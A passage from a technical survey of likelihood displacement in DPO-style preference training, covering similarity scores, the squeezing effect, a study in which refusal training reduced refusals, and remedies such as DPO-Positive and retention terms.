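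On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model, averaged over three runs. Preferred responses lost much of their probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and when training with IPO instead of DPO.

The researchers repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity: edit distance adjusted for length, which earlier work had linked to displacement, and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. In almost all the subsets chosen with these measures, preferred responses became more likely on average, and the few decreases were small.

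The test compares groups of pairs, so it does not show how well the score predicts the change for an individual pair. Each copy also trained only on pairs with similar scores, whereas a normal training run mixes pairs with different scores.

Response length complicates the interpretation. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response is often longer than the preferred one, and in low-scoring pairs it is often shorter. The reason is that hidden embeddings tend to point in broadly similar directions: for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the two responses' embeddings are positive. The CHES score then depends heavily on how many terms each sum contains. If every inner product had the same value c, the score would be

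$$\mathrm{CHES} = c\,|y^{+}|\,\big(|y^{-}| - |y^{+}|\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. A preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 150 would score 5,000c, while the same lengths with the labels swapped would score −7,500c.

Razin and colleagues did not compare the score with the difference in length between the two responses, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from length alone. Length may itself contribute to displacement, since standard DPO sums over tokens and a longer dispreferred response will often have a larger gradient. Razin and colleagues also defined a version of the score that averages embeddings instead of summing them, and used it to filter training data.

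Similar likelihood of the two responses is another possible sign of an ambiguous pair, but it appears to be a weak one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* classes a pair as "noisy" if the reference policy's log probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. Removing these pairs before DPO made little difference to win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fell from 24.1% to 23.9% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The experiment measured answer quality rather than displacement, so it is only indirect evidence about which pairs cause displacement.

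### Capacity, dataset size and spillover

The single-pair experiments showed that displacement requires neither limited model capacity nor a large dataset. The theory supports the conclusion about capacity, because the probability of the preferred response can fall even when training is assumed to move every hidden embedding freely, which is more flexibility than any real network has. A small model might still show more displacement than a large one if it represents different texts more similarly, but these experiments do not isolate that effect.

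Additional training pairs can still add to the fall, because the change in one preferred response then includes a contribution from every pair j:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^{+}_{i}) \approx \sum_{j} a_{j}\,\langle g_{w,i},\; g_{w,j} - g_{l,j}\rangle$$

Razin and colleagues derived this contribution for one-token responses to different prompts. It is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which was positive for every pair they checked in one dataset. When the inner product is positive, the contribution's sign depends on the tokens involved.

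Suppose one prompt has the preferred token "Yes", to which the model gives a probability of 0.70. A second prompt's pair can affect it in three ways:

- **Same preferred token.** If the second pair also prefers "Yes", training on it makes "Yes" more likely for the first prompt.
- **Contradictory preference.** If the second pair prefers "No" to "Yes", training on it makes "Yes" less likely for the first prompt.
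- **Unrelated preference.** If the second pair prefers "Sure" to "Never", the result depends on the probabilities of these tokens for the first prompt. If "Sure" has 0.10 and "Never" 0.02, "Yes" becomes less likely. The coefficient is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08.

As the third case shows, pairs can lower the likelihood of each other's preferred responses even when they don't conflict. The effect of one such pair may be small, but a dataset can contain thousands of them.

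In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) observed a similar effect with full responses. After one DPO step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, the dispreferred one became less likely, and most other responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the training data. After one step on a whole dataset, however, many preferred responses became less likely.

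Kim and colleagues proved that a DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model predicts. At the start of training, the model predicts a one-half chance of winning for every comparison, so a response that won its only comparison should become more likely. In practice, it can become less likely. The theorem leaves out how training on one response affects others through shared parameters, and Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to this effect between responses with related meanings.

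Spillover from other pairs is compatible with the displacement that Razin and colleagues found with a single pair. Whether training on a pair lowers the likelihood of its own preferred response depends on the pair's gradients. The pair that Kim and colleagues trained on alone evidently did not have this effect, but training on other pairs can then reverse its gain. Kim and colleagues describe the isolated step for only one pair, so it is unclear how many of the responses that fell during training on the full dataset would also have fallen if each pair had been trained on alone. Their experiment also does not separate similarity in meaning from other reasons for gradients to overlap, such as shared wording or format.

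### A related effect in reinforcement learning

Any method that makes some responses less likely can also lower the probability of the responses it is meant to favour. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used to train models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that correct answers sometimes gained very little probability or lost some. They called this "lazy likelihood displacement", a broader term than likelihood displacement because it includes small gains.

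In one study, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were tested on mathematics questions, with a single update for each question and a reset afterwards. Removing the downward push on incorrect answers let the correct ones gain much more probability, several times more for many of the worst-affected questions. For those questions, the incorrect answers were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. The study's theoretical analysis also treats embeddings as free parameters and contains the same kind of inner products between the embeddings of correct and incorrect answers.

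Lowering the probability of incorrect answers was still useful overall. Without this downward push, Qwen-Math-1.5B's average performance on mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.3%, and some correct answers gained less probability than under ordinary GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead weakened the push only on the tokens in incorrect answers that most limited the rise in correct answers' probability. This improved results in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

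## Where the lost probability goes and when that does harm

A fall in the preferred response's probability does harm only if the lost probability goes to worse responses. Researchers can check this directly when responses are one token long, because the model computes a probability for every alternative.

### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues ran this check with 1,000 prompts from Persona, a dataset for testing which attitudes a model expresses. Each prompt asks whether the model would make a given statement, and some of the statements express the view that the end justifies the means. The researchers first fine-tuned each model to answer in one word. For statements expressing that view, the target was "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps", picked at random, and for the others it was "Yes" or a similar word.

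They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred and one dispreferred word. They repeated this ten times with different prompts and dropped any run in which the loss rose at any step, which left at least five runs for each model and pair of words. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs, and the words that gained probability.

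| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Largest fall | Gaining words with the same meaning | Gaining words with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | forms of "yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | forms of "no" | forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | forms of "yes" | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
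| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | forms of "yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

How far the preferred answer's probability falls is a poor guide to the harm. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", it lost almost all its probability for "Yes", but the answer a user would see hardly changed. By step 100, the probability of "yes" had risen by 0.69 with a leading space and by 0.26 without one, and models treat both as different tokens from "Yes". Gemma-2B's probability for "No" fell much less, but some of the gain went to "Yeah", which means the opposite. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the preferred and dispreferred words were close in meaning.

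These harmful gains were mostly short-lived. After five steps of training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the top three gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, no form of "yes" was in the top three in any run, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90.

In four of the six rows, the preferred word was more likely after 100 steps than before DPO began. "Sure", for example, dipped to 0.39 in Llama-3-8B but ended 0.86 above its starting point. At most two rows therefore show displacement on average under the definition that compares the start and end of training. The experiment shows that a few steps can move probability to an opposite answer, but it is weaker evidence about where the probability ends up after a longer run.

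The initial fine-tuning also mattered. When Razin and colleagues skipped it, words with another meaning gained noticeably only in Gemma-2B.

### Why an opposite word can gain

Razin and colleagues explain these gains with the tokens' unembeddings. For one-token responses, they proved that the log probability of any third token z changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-}\rangle + c$$

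where W₊ and W₋ are the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens and c is the same for every z. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose unembeddings point in the direction W₊ − W₋. This direction can differ greatly from that of W₊ itself.

Suppose unembeddings have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic it is. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 2), "Nope" is (2, 0.5) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Preferring "No" to "Never" gives the direction (−1, −2), the first unembedding minus the second, which points away from both negation and emphasis. Its inner product is +2 with "Yes" and −3 with "Nope", so "Yes" gains on "Nope" even though "No" is the preferred answer. Preferring "No" to "Yes" gives the direction (4, 0), whose inner product with "Nope" is +8, so the gain goes to a synonym of "No".

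The subtraction cancels what the two words share, which for "No" and "Never" is their negative meaning. Most of what remains has little to do with the preferred word. Razin and colleagues tested this by splitting W₊ − W₋ into a part parallel to W₊ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs in the table. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the parallel part.

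The test only partly supports the explanation. For "Yes" and "No" in Gemma-2B, the part at right angles was also much longer (2.57 against 0.94), but only forms of "yes" gained noticeable probability. The split shows that unrelated words have room to gain, but it does not predict which pairs will cause harm.

For longer responses, the rate of change also depends on how the hidden embeddings of a candidate response align with those of the preferred and dispreferred ones. Each alignment has a coefficient that can be positive or negative, and Razin and colleagues could not say which sign is typical for an arbitrary response. They found that responses that begin like the preferred one generally get an extra upward push, and those that begin like the dispreferred one an extra downward push, but they did not otherwise determine which full responses gain probability.

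### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect predicts more specifically that the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes the effect as a global force that adds to the more local effects of training on a preference pair.

The effect follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. For each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit. It exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. Lowering the log probability of a dispreferred token by gradient descent on the logits, with step size η, changes them as follows:

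- The dispreferred token's logit falls by η(1 − π₋), where π₋ is its probability.
- Every other token's logit rises by η times that token's own probability.

A token with probability 0.60 thus receives six times the boost of a token with probability 0.10, and exponentiation increases the ratio between their probabilities. The table shows one step with η = 1 for a four-token vocabulary.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
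|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.059 |

Pushing down D, the least likely token, raises A's probability by 0.108, although D's falls by only 0.037. The rest comes from B and C, which were not in the loss. Pushing down A, the most likely token, instead raises the probability of all the others.

For a small step, the change in the log probability of a token i other than the dispreferred one is

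$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \eta\,\Big(\pi_i + \pi_{-} - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big)$$

A token gains probability only if its current probability exceeds Σπ² − π₋, the sum of all tokens' squared probabilities minus the dispreferred token's probability. If D is the dispreferred token, this threshold is 0.385 and only A exceeds it. If A is the dispreferred token, the threshold is negative, so every other token exceeds it. The less likely the dispreferred token already is, the fewer tokens gain.

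Ren's thesis uses this to explain why the preferred response often gains probability at first and loses it later. As DPO continues, the dispreferred response becomes very unlikely, and pushing it down further lowers the probability of every output except the model's most likely one. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises the effect in the same way and proposes weakening the downward push on the dispreferred response.

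DPO limits its own updates by shrinking a pair's weight σ(−m) as the margin m grows, but this takes effect late. With β = 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only once the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, blames "easy negatives", pairs on which the loss is already small but the gradient from the dispreferred response often remains disproportionately large and noisy.

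Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot lower the preferred response's probability in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed. This follows from the logit updates. Raising the preferred token adds η(1 − π₊) to its logit and subtracts η times each other token's probability from that token's logit. Lowering the dispreferred token adds η times each other token's probability to that token's logit. These probability terms cancel, so DPO raises the preferred token's logit by η, lowers the dispreferred token's by η, and leaves all other logits unchanged, however likely those tokens are.

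This cancellation requires both pushes to act on the same prediction. Once two longer responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so the downward push on the dispreferred response has no matching upward push in that context, and squeezing can occur there. Whether it spreads to the preferred response's contexts depends on the parameters the two sets of contexts share.

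Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and dispreferred responses before DPO, which raises the dispreferred response's starting probability. In the example above, suppose fine-tuning raises D from 0.05 to 0.30 and the others shrink in proportion. The threshold for gaining probability then drops from 0.385 to 0.025, and A, B and C all gain when DPO pushes D down. The benefit should fade if DPO later makes the dispreferred response very unlikely again.

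*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimiser instead. It analyses the residual, the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the training target. Pushing down dispreferred responses makes this gap grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation penalises curvature by favouring parameters around which the loss stays low, and the paper predicts that this weakens squeezing. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, although a preferred response can lose probability without the model's most likely output gaining it.

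Squeezing concentrates probability on the model's most likely output. This may improve what users see if that output is a good answer, but if it is wrong, the model becomes more likely to make an error that does not appear in the preference data.

### Training a model to refuse can make it comply

To study harm in responses of ordinary length, Razin and colleagues chose the task of refusing unsafe requests, where good and bad outcomes are easy to tell apart. They took their prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 such requests. They excluded 15 and used 85% of the rest, about 370, for training.

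Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each generated two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled the answers as refusals or non-refusals, and the researchers ranked refusals higher. When both answers were of the same type, PairRM, a small reward model, picked the winner. Picking the winner at random in these cases led to similar results.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. One pass of DPO over the training data then had the reverse of its intended effect:

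| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Average change in log probability of preferred responses | −59.2 | −48.1 |

These are rates on the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. After training, a model complied with some requests that it had refused twice before. IPO caused the same kind of failure. The researchers trained only for refusal, so the result cannot be explained by the trade-off often seen in safety training, where a model loses some helpfulness as it learns to refuse more.

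When both responses in a preference pair are refusals, the pair is evidence only that one refusal is better than the other, not that refusing is better than complying. For example, a preference for "No" over "Never" gives no information about "Yes". DPO lowers the probability of the dispreferred refusal, and because the two refusals are similar, the probability of the preferred one falls too. The lost probability can go to other responses, including compliant answers.

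Displacement may not simply send probability to the opposite type of answer. Razin and colleagues trained one copy of each model on only the pairs with two refusals and another on only the pairs with two compliant answers. In both cases, preferred responses lost probability and refusal rates fell about as much as they did with the full dataset. If probability had simply moved to the opposite type of answer, training on two compliant answers should have produced more refusals. Perhaps it did not because training on such pairs also directly rewards a compliant answer.

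Razin and colleagues used an aggressive learning rate. For each model, they tried five rates and kept the largest one for which the loss ended lower than it began. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁷ in their single-prompt experiment. The results with the higher rate show how badly training can turn out even when the loss falls, but the drop might be smaller at a lower rate.

### Comparing the remedies

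Razin and colleagues tested three ways to prevent the drop in refusals. The first added a retention term to the loss. They tried three weights for it and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training set.

The second was to replace the pairs with "gold" data, in which the preferred response to each prompt was a refusal and the dispreferred one was not. A range of other models wrote the responses, and people labelled them.

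The third was to keep only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, using the version of the score that averages embeddings to limit the influence of length:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}} = \Big\langle \frac{H^{+}}{|y^{+}|},\, \frac{H^{-}}{|y^{-}|}\Big\rangle - \Big\|\frac{H^{+}}{|y^{+}|}\Big\|^2$$

Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high scores, so the filter mainly removed them and kept pairs with one answer of each type.

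| Training | Change in preferred log probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in preferred log probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with retention term | +20.2 | +28.6 | drop prevented |
| DPO on gold data | +54.6 | +24.9 | drop prevented |
| DPO on filtered data | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the retention term |

Filtering the pairs led to more refusals than the retention term did, even though the preferred responses still lost much of their probability. The fall was therefore not harmful in itself. When the pairs contrasted refusing with complying, the probability lost by the preferred refusals evidently went to other refusals. The retention term stopped the fall but could not add this contrast to pairs that lacked it.

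The comparison has two weaknesses. The filter left only about 18 of the 370 pairs, so the model also trained on far less data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Razin and colleagues do not report a run on a random 5% of the pairs, which would separate the effect of choosing certain pairs from that of training less. The run on the gold data also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a fifth of that in the other runs, and part of its advantage may come from the lower rate.

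Razin and colleagues tested CHES filtering on a narrow task with two small models and leave open whether it improves ordinary instruction following. For refusal training, a developer could get much the same result without the CHES score by discarding pairs in which both answers are of the same type.

### Tasks with few correct answers

Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics than in open-ended writing. A request for a poem has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another. A mathematics question usually has one correct result, and most changes to a correct solution make it wrong. Razin and colleagues argue that almost any displacement is catastrophic when only a few responses are correct, and they cite several earlier papers in which DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

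A model can still answer correctly after the exact text of the preferred response becomes unlikely, because many different texts can reach the same correct result. In the printer example from Lan and colleagues, the model could still have reached "12 minutes" through a differently worded solution, however unlikely the preferred one became. Any single 200-token solution has negligible probability both before and after training. Whether the model answers correctly depends on the total probability of all the solutions that reach the right result, which cannot be inferred from the log probability of the preferred one.

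The risk is even greater in mathematics because the two responses in a pair often share most of their steps. If a wrong solution differs from a right one only in its last line, lowering the wrong solution's probability also affects the correct reasoning before that line. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning.

### Evidence that the fall can be harmless

DPO has improved many widely used models, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction following. One explanation is that displacement smooths the model's distribution over acceptable answers. The preferred response is only one of many such answers, and supervised fine-tuning may have made its exact wording too likely. Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 0.5 before DPO, and afterwards it and four equally good answers have 0.1 each. Its probability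 has fallen by 80%, but the model's answers are as good as before and more varied. The squeezing effect would instead concentrate probability on one output, so the same fall in the preferred response's probability can accompany either more or less variety.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and measured the log-ratio of each token in the responses. When Llama was trained with DPO, the log-ratios of most tokens moved by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest fall in each response was typically about 10. That fall alone makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely.

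The other two models had similar outliers. For Mistral, Im and colleagues list 2,880 outliers among 58,655 tokens, with an average log-ratio of −4.09, compared with −0.30 over all tokens. About 5% of tokens therefore account for about two thirds of the net fall. For OLMo, fewer than 2% of tokens account for a similar share. Im and colleagues conclude that displacement hardly affects most of a response, which would explain why a model's answers can improve while its preferred responses become less likely.

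Many of the outliers have little meaning on their own. Full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" were common among them, and over half of Mistral's were word fragments. If a line break becomes less likely, the model may only be changing its formatting. But over a third of OLMo's outliers were content words.

A fall concentrated in one token can also do great harm, depending on the token. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and its log probability falls by 10, its new probability is about 0.00004. The model will then almost always write a different token there, and the rest of the response will depend on that token. In a refusal, the lost token could be the "cannot" in "I cannot help with that". The same fall in the log probability of an already unlikely token would have almost no effect on what the model writes.

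Unlikely tokens have larger gradients than nearly certain ones, but Im and colleagues overstate the effect. They argue that unlikely tokens dominate the gradient because the gradient of a log probability divides by the token's probability. But the gradient of the probability itself is also small for an unlikely token, which largely cancels the division. Measured on the logits, an unlikely token has a gradient of ordinary length, while that of a nearly certain token is close to zero.

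### Whether preventing the fall improves the model

Im and colleagues also tested what happens when training discourages the loss of probability. Their method, N-DPO, averages log probabilities over tokens and adds a penalty for any change in the pair's combined probability:

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_{\theta}(y^{+}) + \bar\pi_{\theta}(y^{-})}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-})}\right)^2$$

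Here π̄ is the length-normalised probability, the response's probability raised to the power 1/|y|, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lets probability move from the dispreferred response to the preferred one, but if both fall, it pushes them back up. On Llama, the penalty kept the preferred responses about as likely as they were before training.

The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, and the average change on seven knowledge and common-sense benchmarks.

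| Model | AlpacaEval 2 before training | DPO | N-DPO | Benchmark change, DPO | Benchmark change, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 23.7% | 25.5% | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8% | 21.7% | 25.0% | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% | −1.6 | +0.7 |

DPO improved open-ended answers in all three models but lowered average scores on questions with fixed answers. This fits the idea that displacement does more harm when few answers are correct, although individual results vary. Llama with DPO gained 4.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but lost 9.6 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

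N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models, which suggests that some of the probability loss was harmful. But averaging over tokens may account for part of the gain. When a separate comparison removed only the penalty and kept the averaging, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by just 0.7 to 1.9 points. The penalty helped less consistently with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference policy. It raised OLMo's win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but increased its average benchmark loss from 0.7 to 4.8 points, and it slightly lowered the other two models' win rates.

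The token measurements also seem inconsistent with the idea that N-DPO works by limiting displacement. For Mistral, the outliers' average log-ratio fell from −4.1 with DPO to −6.0 with N-DPO, and the lowest fell from −23 to −40. The average over all tokens fell too, from −0.30 to −0.48, and OLMo changed similarly. Both models still scored better with N-DPO. The penalty wasn't the only difference between the runs, because Im and colleagues tuned each method separately and N-DPO ended up with about three times DPO's learning rate for all three models.

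Keeping the preferred response likely does not guarantee quality either. In the same tests, DPO with a retention term scored only 4.1% on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama, far below the untrained model's 18.8%. That result may not be reliable, because Im and colleagues report two very different scores for this method on the older AlpacaEval 1, 76.4% and 93.5%, so the settings may matter a great deal. For Mistral, the retention term gave the best benchmark average of any method, a gain of 3.9 points, but a lower win rate than plain DPO.

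The downward push that causes displacement can be useful, as Deng and colleagues found when they removed it in reinforcement learning. A method that prevents displacement by weakening this push may therefore also reduce what the model learns from bad answers.

### What would make a fall benign

Let q(y) be the quality of a response. Training changes the average quality of a model's answers to a prompt by

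$$\sum_{y} \big[\pi_{\mathrm{fin}}(y \mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid x)\big]\, q(y) = \delta\,\big(\bar q_{\mathrm{gain}} - \bar q_{\mathrm{loss}}\big)$$

Here δ is the total probability that moved. The two averages are the mean quality of the responses that gained probability and of those that lost it, with each response weighted by the size of its change. The answers improve if the responses that gained probability are better on average than those that lost it.

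This condition is weaker than the definition of benign displacement, which requires the gaining responses to be as good as the preferred one. It is weaker because the dispreferred response also loses probability, and replacing it is an improvement. In the earlier example of state B, the preferred response fell from 0.40 to 0.20, the dispreferred one fell from 0.40 to 0.033, and all others together rose from 0.20 to 0.767. Suppose the preferred response has a quality of 0.9 and the dispreferred one 0.5. The model's answers then improve as long as the other responses average more than about 0.64 in quality, whereas benign displacement would require them to match the preferred response's 0.9.

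The result also depends on the test prompts. A test of general helpfulness contains few unsafe requests, so a model could score higher on it while losing the ability to refuse. Im and colleagues measured answer quality and benchmark scores but not refusals, and Razin and colleagues measured refusals but not general quality. Neither experiment rules out that the same training run could look harmless on general prompts and catastrophic on unsafe ones.

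## Anchoring by adding a term that keeps the preferred response likely

The most direct way to stop the preferred response from losing probability is to add a term to the loss that rewards its likelihood. Two designs from early 2024 do this. DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference policy. The other design adds a retention term, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, which rewards its likelihood throughout training.

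### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024) to prevent the displacement they had observed in pairs of nearly identical responses. Their loss subtracts a penalty from the margin m:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(m - \lambda \max(0,\, -s(y^{+}))\big)$$

The constant λ scales the penalty. If the preferred response's score s(y⁺) is zero or higher, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. If the score is negative, the expression inside σ becomes (1 + λ)s(y⁺) − s(y⁻), so the preferred response's score counts 1 + λ times as much as the dispreferred one's.

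The added term distinguishes the two states in the earlier example, which have the same DPO loss of 0.154. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the loss is still 0.154 in state A, where the preferred response's probability rose from 0.40 to 0.60, but it is 0.288 in state B, where that probability fell to 0.20.

The penalty discourages displacement but does not rule it out. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, note that the loss still approaches zero as the dispreferred response's probability approaches zero, whatever positive probability the preferred response keeps. Once the preferred response is below its reference likelihood, a model can halve that response's probability and keep the loss unchanged by dividing the dispreferred response's probability by 2^(1+λ). With λ = 1 the factor is 4, compared with 2 under DPO.

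Papers often shorten DPO-Positive to DPOP, but *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses that abbreviation for a different method, which penalises the answer the reference policy produces by always picking the most likely token. It applies this penalty only to pairs that the trained model still misranks.

### The retention term

A retention term adds the negative log probability of the preferred response to the DPO loss:

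$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_{\theta}(y^{+} \mid x)$$

The retention weight γ is a positive constant. Because the reference probability is fixed during training, adding the term is equivalent to rewarding the preferred response's score with a weight of γ/β. Unlike DPO-Positive's term, it still pushes up the preferred response's likelihood after that likelihood has passed its reference value. In the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, any split of probability between the preferred response and the unseen one minimises the DPO loss. Adding the term leaves a single minimum, at which the preferred response has a probability of 1.

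Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derived the term from a worst-case argument and called the result regularised preference optimisation (RPO). Preference data contain little information about responses unlike those in the dataset, so a learned reward may overrate them. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function that still fits the data:

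$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y_0)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + L_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)\Big\}$$

L_pref(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward on the preference pairs, and η sets how pessimistic the search is. The baseline π_base can be any distribution of responses that the data cover well. The experiments use the distribution of preferred responses.

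This objective looks hard to optimise, but it reduces to a simple loss:

1. Under certain conditions, for instance if the set of possible reward functions is convex, the maximisation and the minimisation can change places.
2. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the reweighted reference policy from the derivation of DPO, and the policy's reward minus its KL penalty equals β log Z(x).
3. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀). By DPO's formula for the reward, this equals −β log[π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)].
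4. The reference probability is a constant, so what remains is a supervised loss on y₀ with weight γ = ηβ, added to the DPO loss.

Liu and colleagues proved a bound on how far the resulting policy's expected reward can fall below that of any policy well covered by the data. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The proof sets both η and β roughly proportional to 1/√N, so the retention weight should shrink about as fast as 1/N. In practice, developers usually tune this weight or use a round number. The guarantee concerns the quality of the policy's answers, not the likelihood of the preferred responses.

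Pang and colleagues had added the same kind of term a month earlier because DPO was giving little or no improvement on reasoning tasks. They divide the log probability of the response by its number of tokens. In each round of training, the model writes new solutions, and each training pair consists of a correct solution and an incorrect one. The model from the previous round serves as the reference policy.

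### How the terms change a training step

Both designs raise the weight on the preferred response's gradient. In the update a·g_w − b·g_l, and leaving out the learning rate, the weights are:

| Loss | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−m) | βσ(−m) |
| DPO-Positive, if the preferred score is negative | (1 + λ)βσ(−m′) | βσ(−m′) |
| DPO with retention term | βσ(−m) + γ | βσ(−m) |

Here m′ is the margin minus the penalty. Changing β alone cannot have this effect because, as Liu and colleagues note, it scales the gradient terms for both responses equally, so the update on a pair keeps its direction.

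In the earlier example with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the preferred response becomes more likely only if a is more than twice b. This requires λ to exceed 1 with DPO-Positive, or γ to exceed βσ(−m), DPO's current gradient weight, with a retention term. These thresholds change with the pair of gradients.

The DPO-Positive penalty has no effect on the first step, because every score starts at zero. In the example, the preferred response's likelihood therefore falls at first, which switches the penalty on. If λ is above 1, that likelihood then rises back to its reference value, where the penalty switches off. It stays close to that value while the dispreferred response's likelihood continues to fall.

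A retention term has a constant weight, γ, while DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows. The table shows the same example with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, and gives changes in log probability per unit of learning rate.

| Margin | DPO's weight | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.110 | +0.080 |
| 1.73 | 0.015 | +0.005 | −0.005 | +0.010 |
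| 2.20 | 0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 | 0 |
| 2.94 | 0.005 | +0.015 | +0.025 | −0.010 |

At first the DPO term dominates and both responses become less likely. At a margin of 1.73, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. At 2.20 the retention term is strong enough to raise both equally, and at larger margins it narrows the gap between them. In a real model the gradients change during training, so the margin need not stop growing at any such point, but the balance still shifts from the DPO term towards the retention term with any fixed γ.

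How soon the retention term outweighs DPO's push on the preferred response depends on whether the supervised loss is divided by response length. Cho and colleagues calculate that with the common settings β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the retention term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. This holds if the supervised loss sums the log probabilities of all tokens. Pang and colleagues used the same settings but divided the supervised loss by length. For a response of 200 tokens, their retention weight is effectively 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial weight of 0.05, and it overtakes DPO's weight only at a margin of about 2.9.

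### The original results

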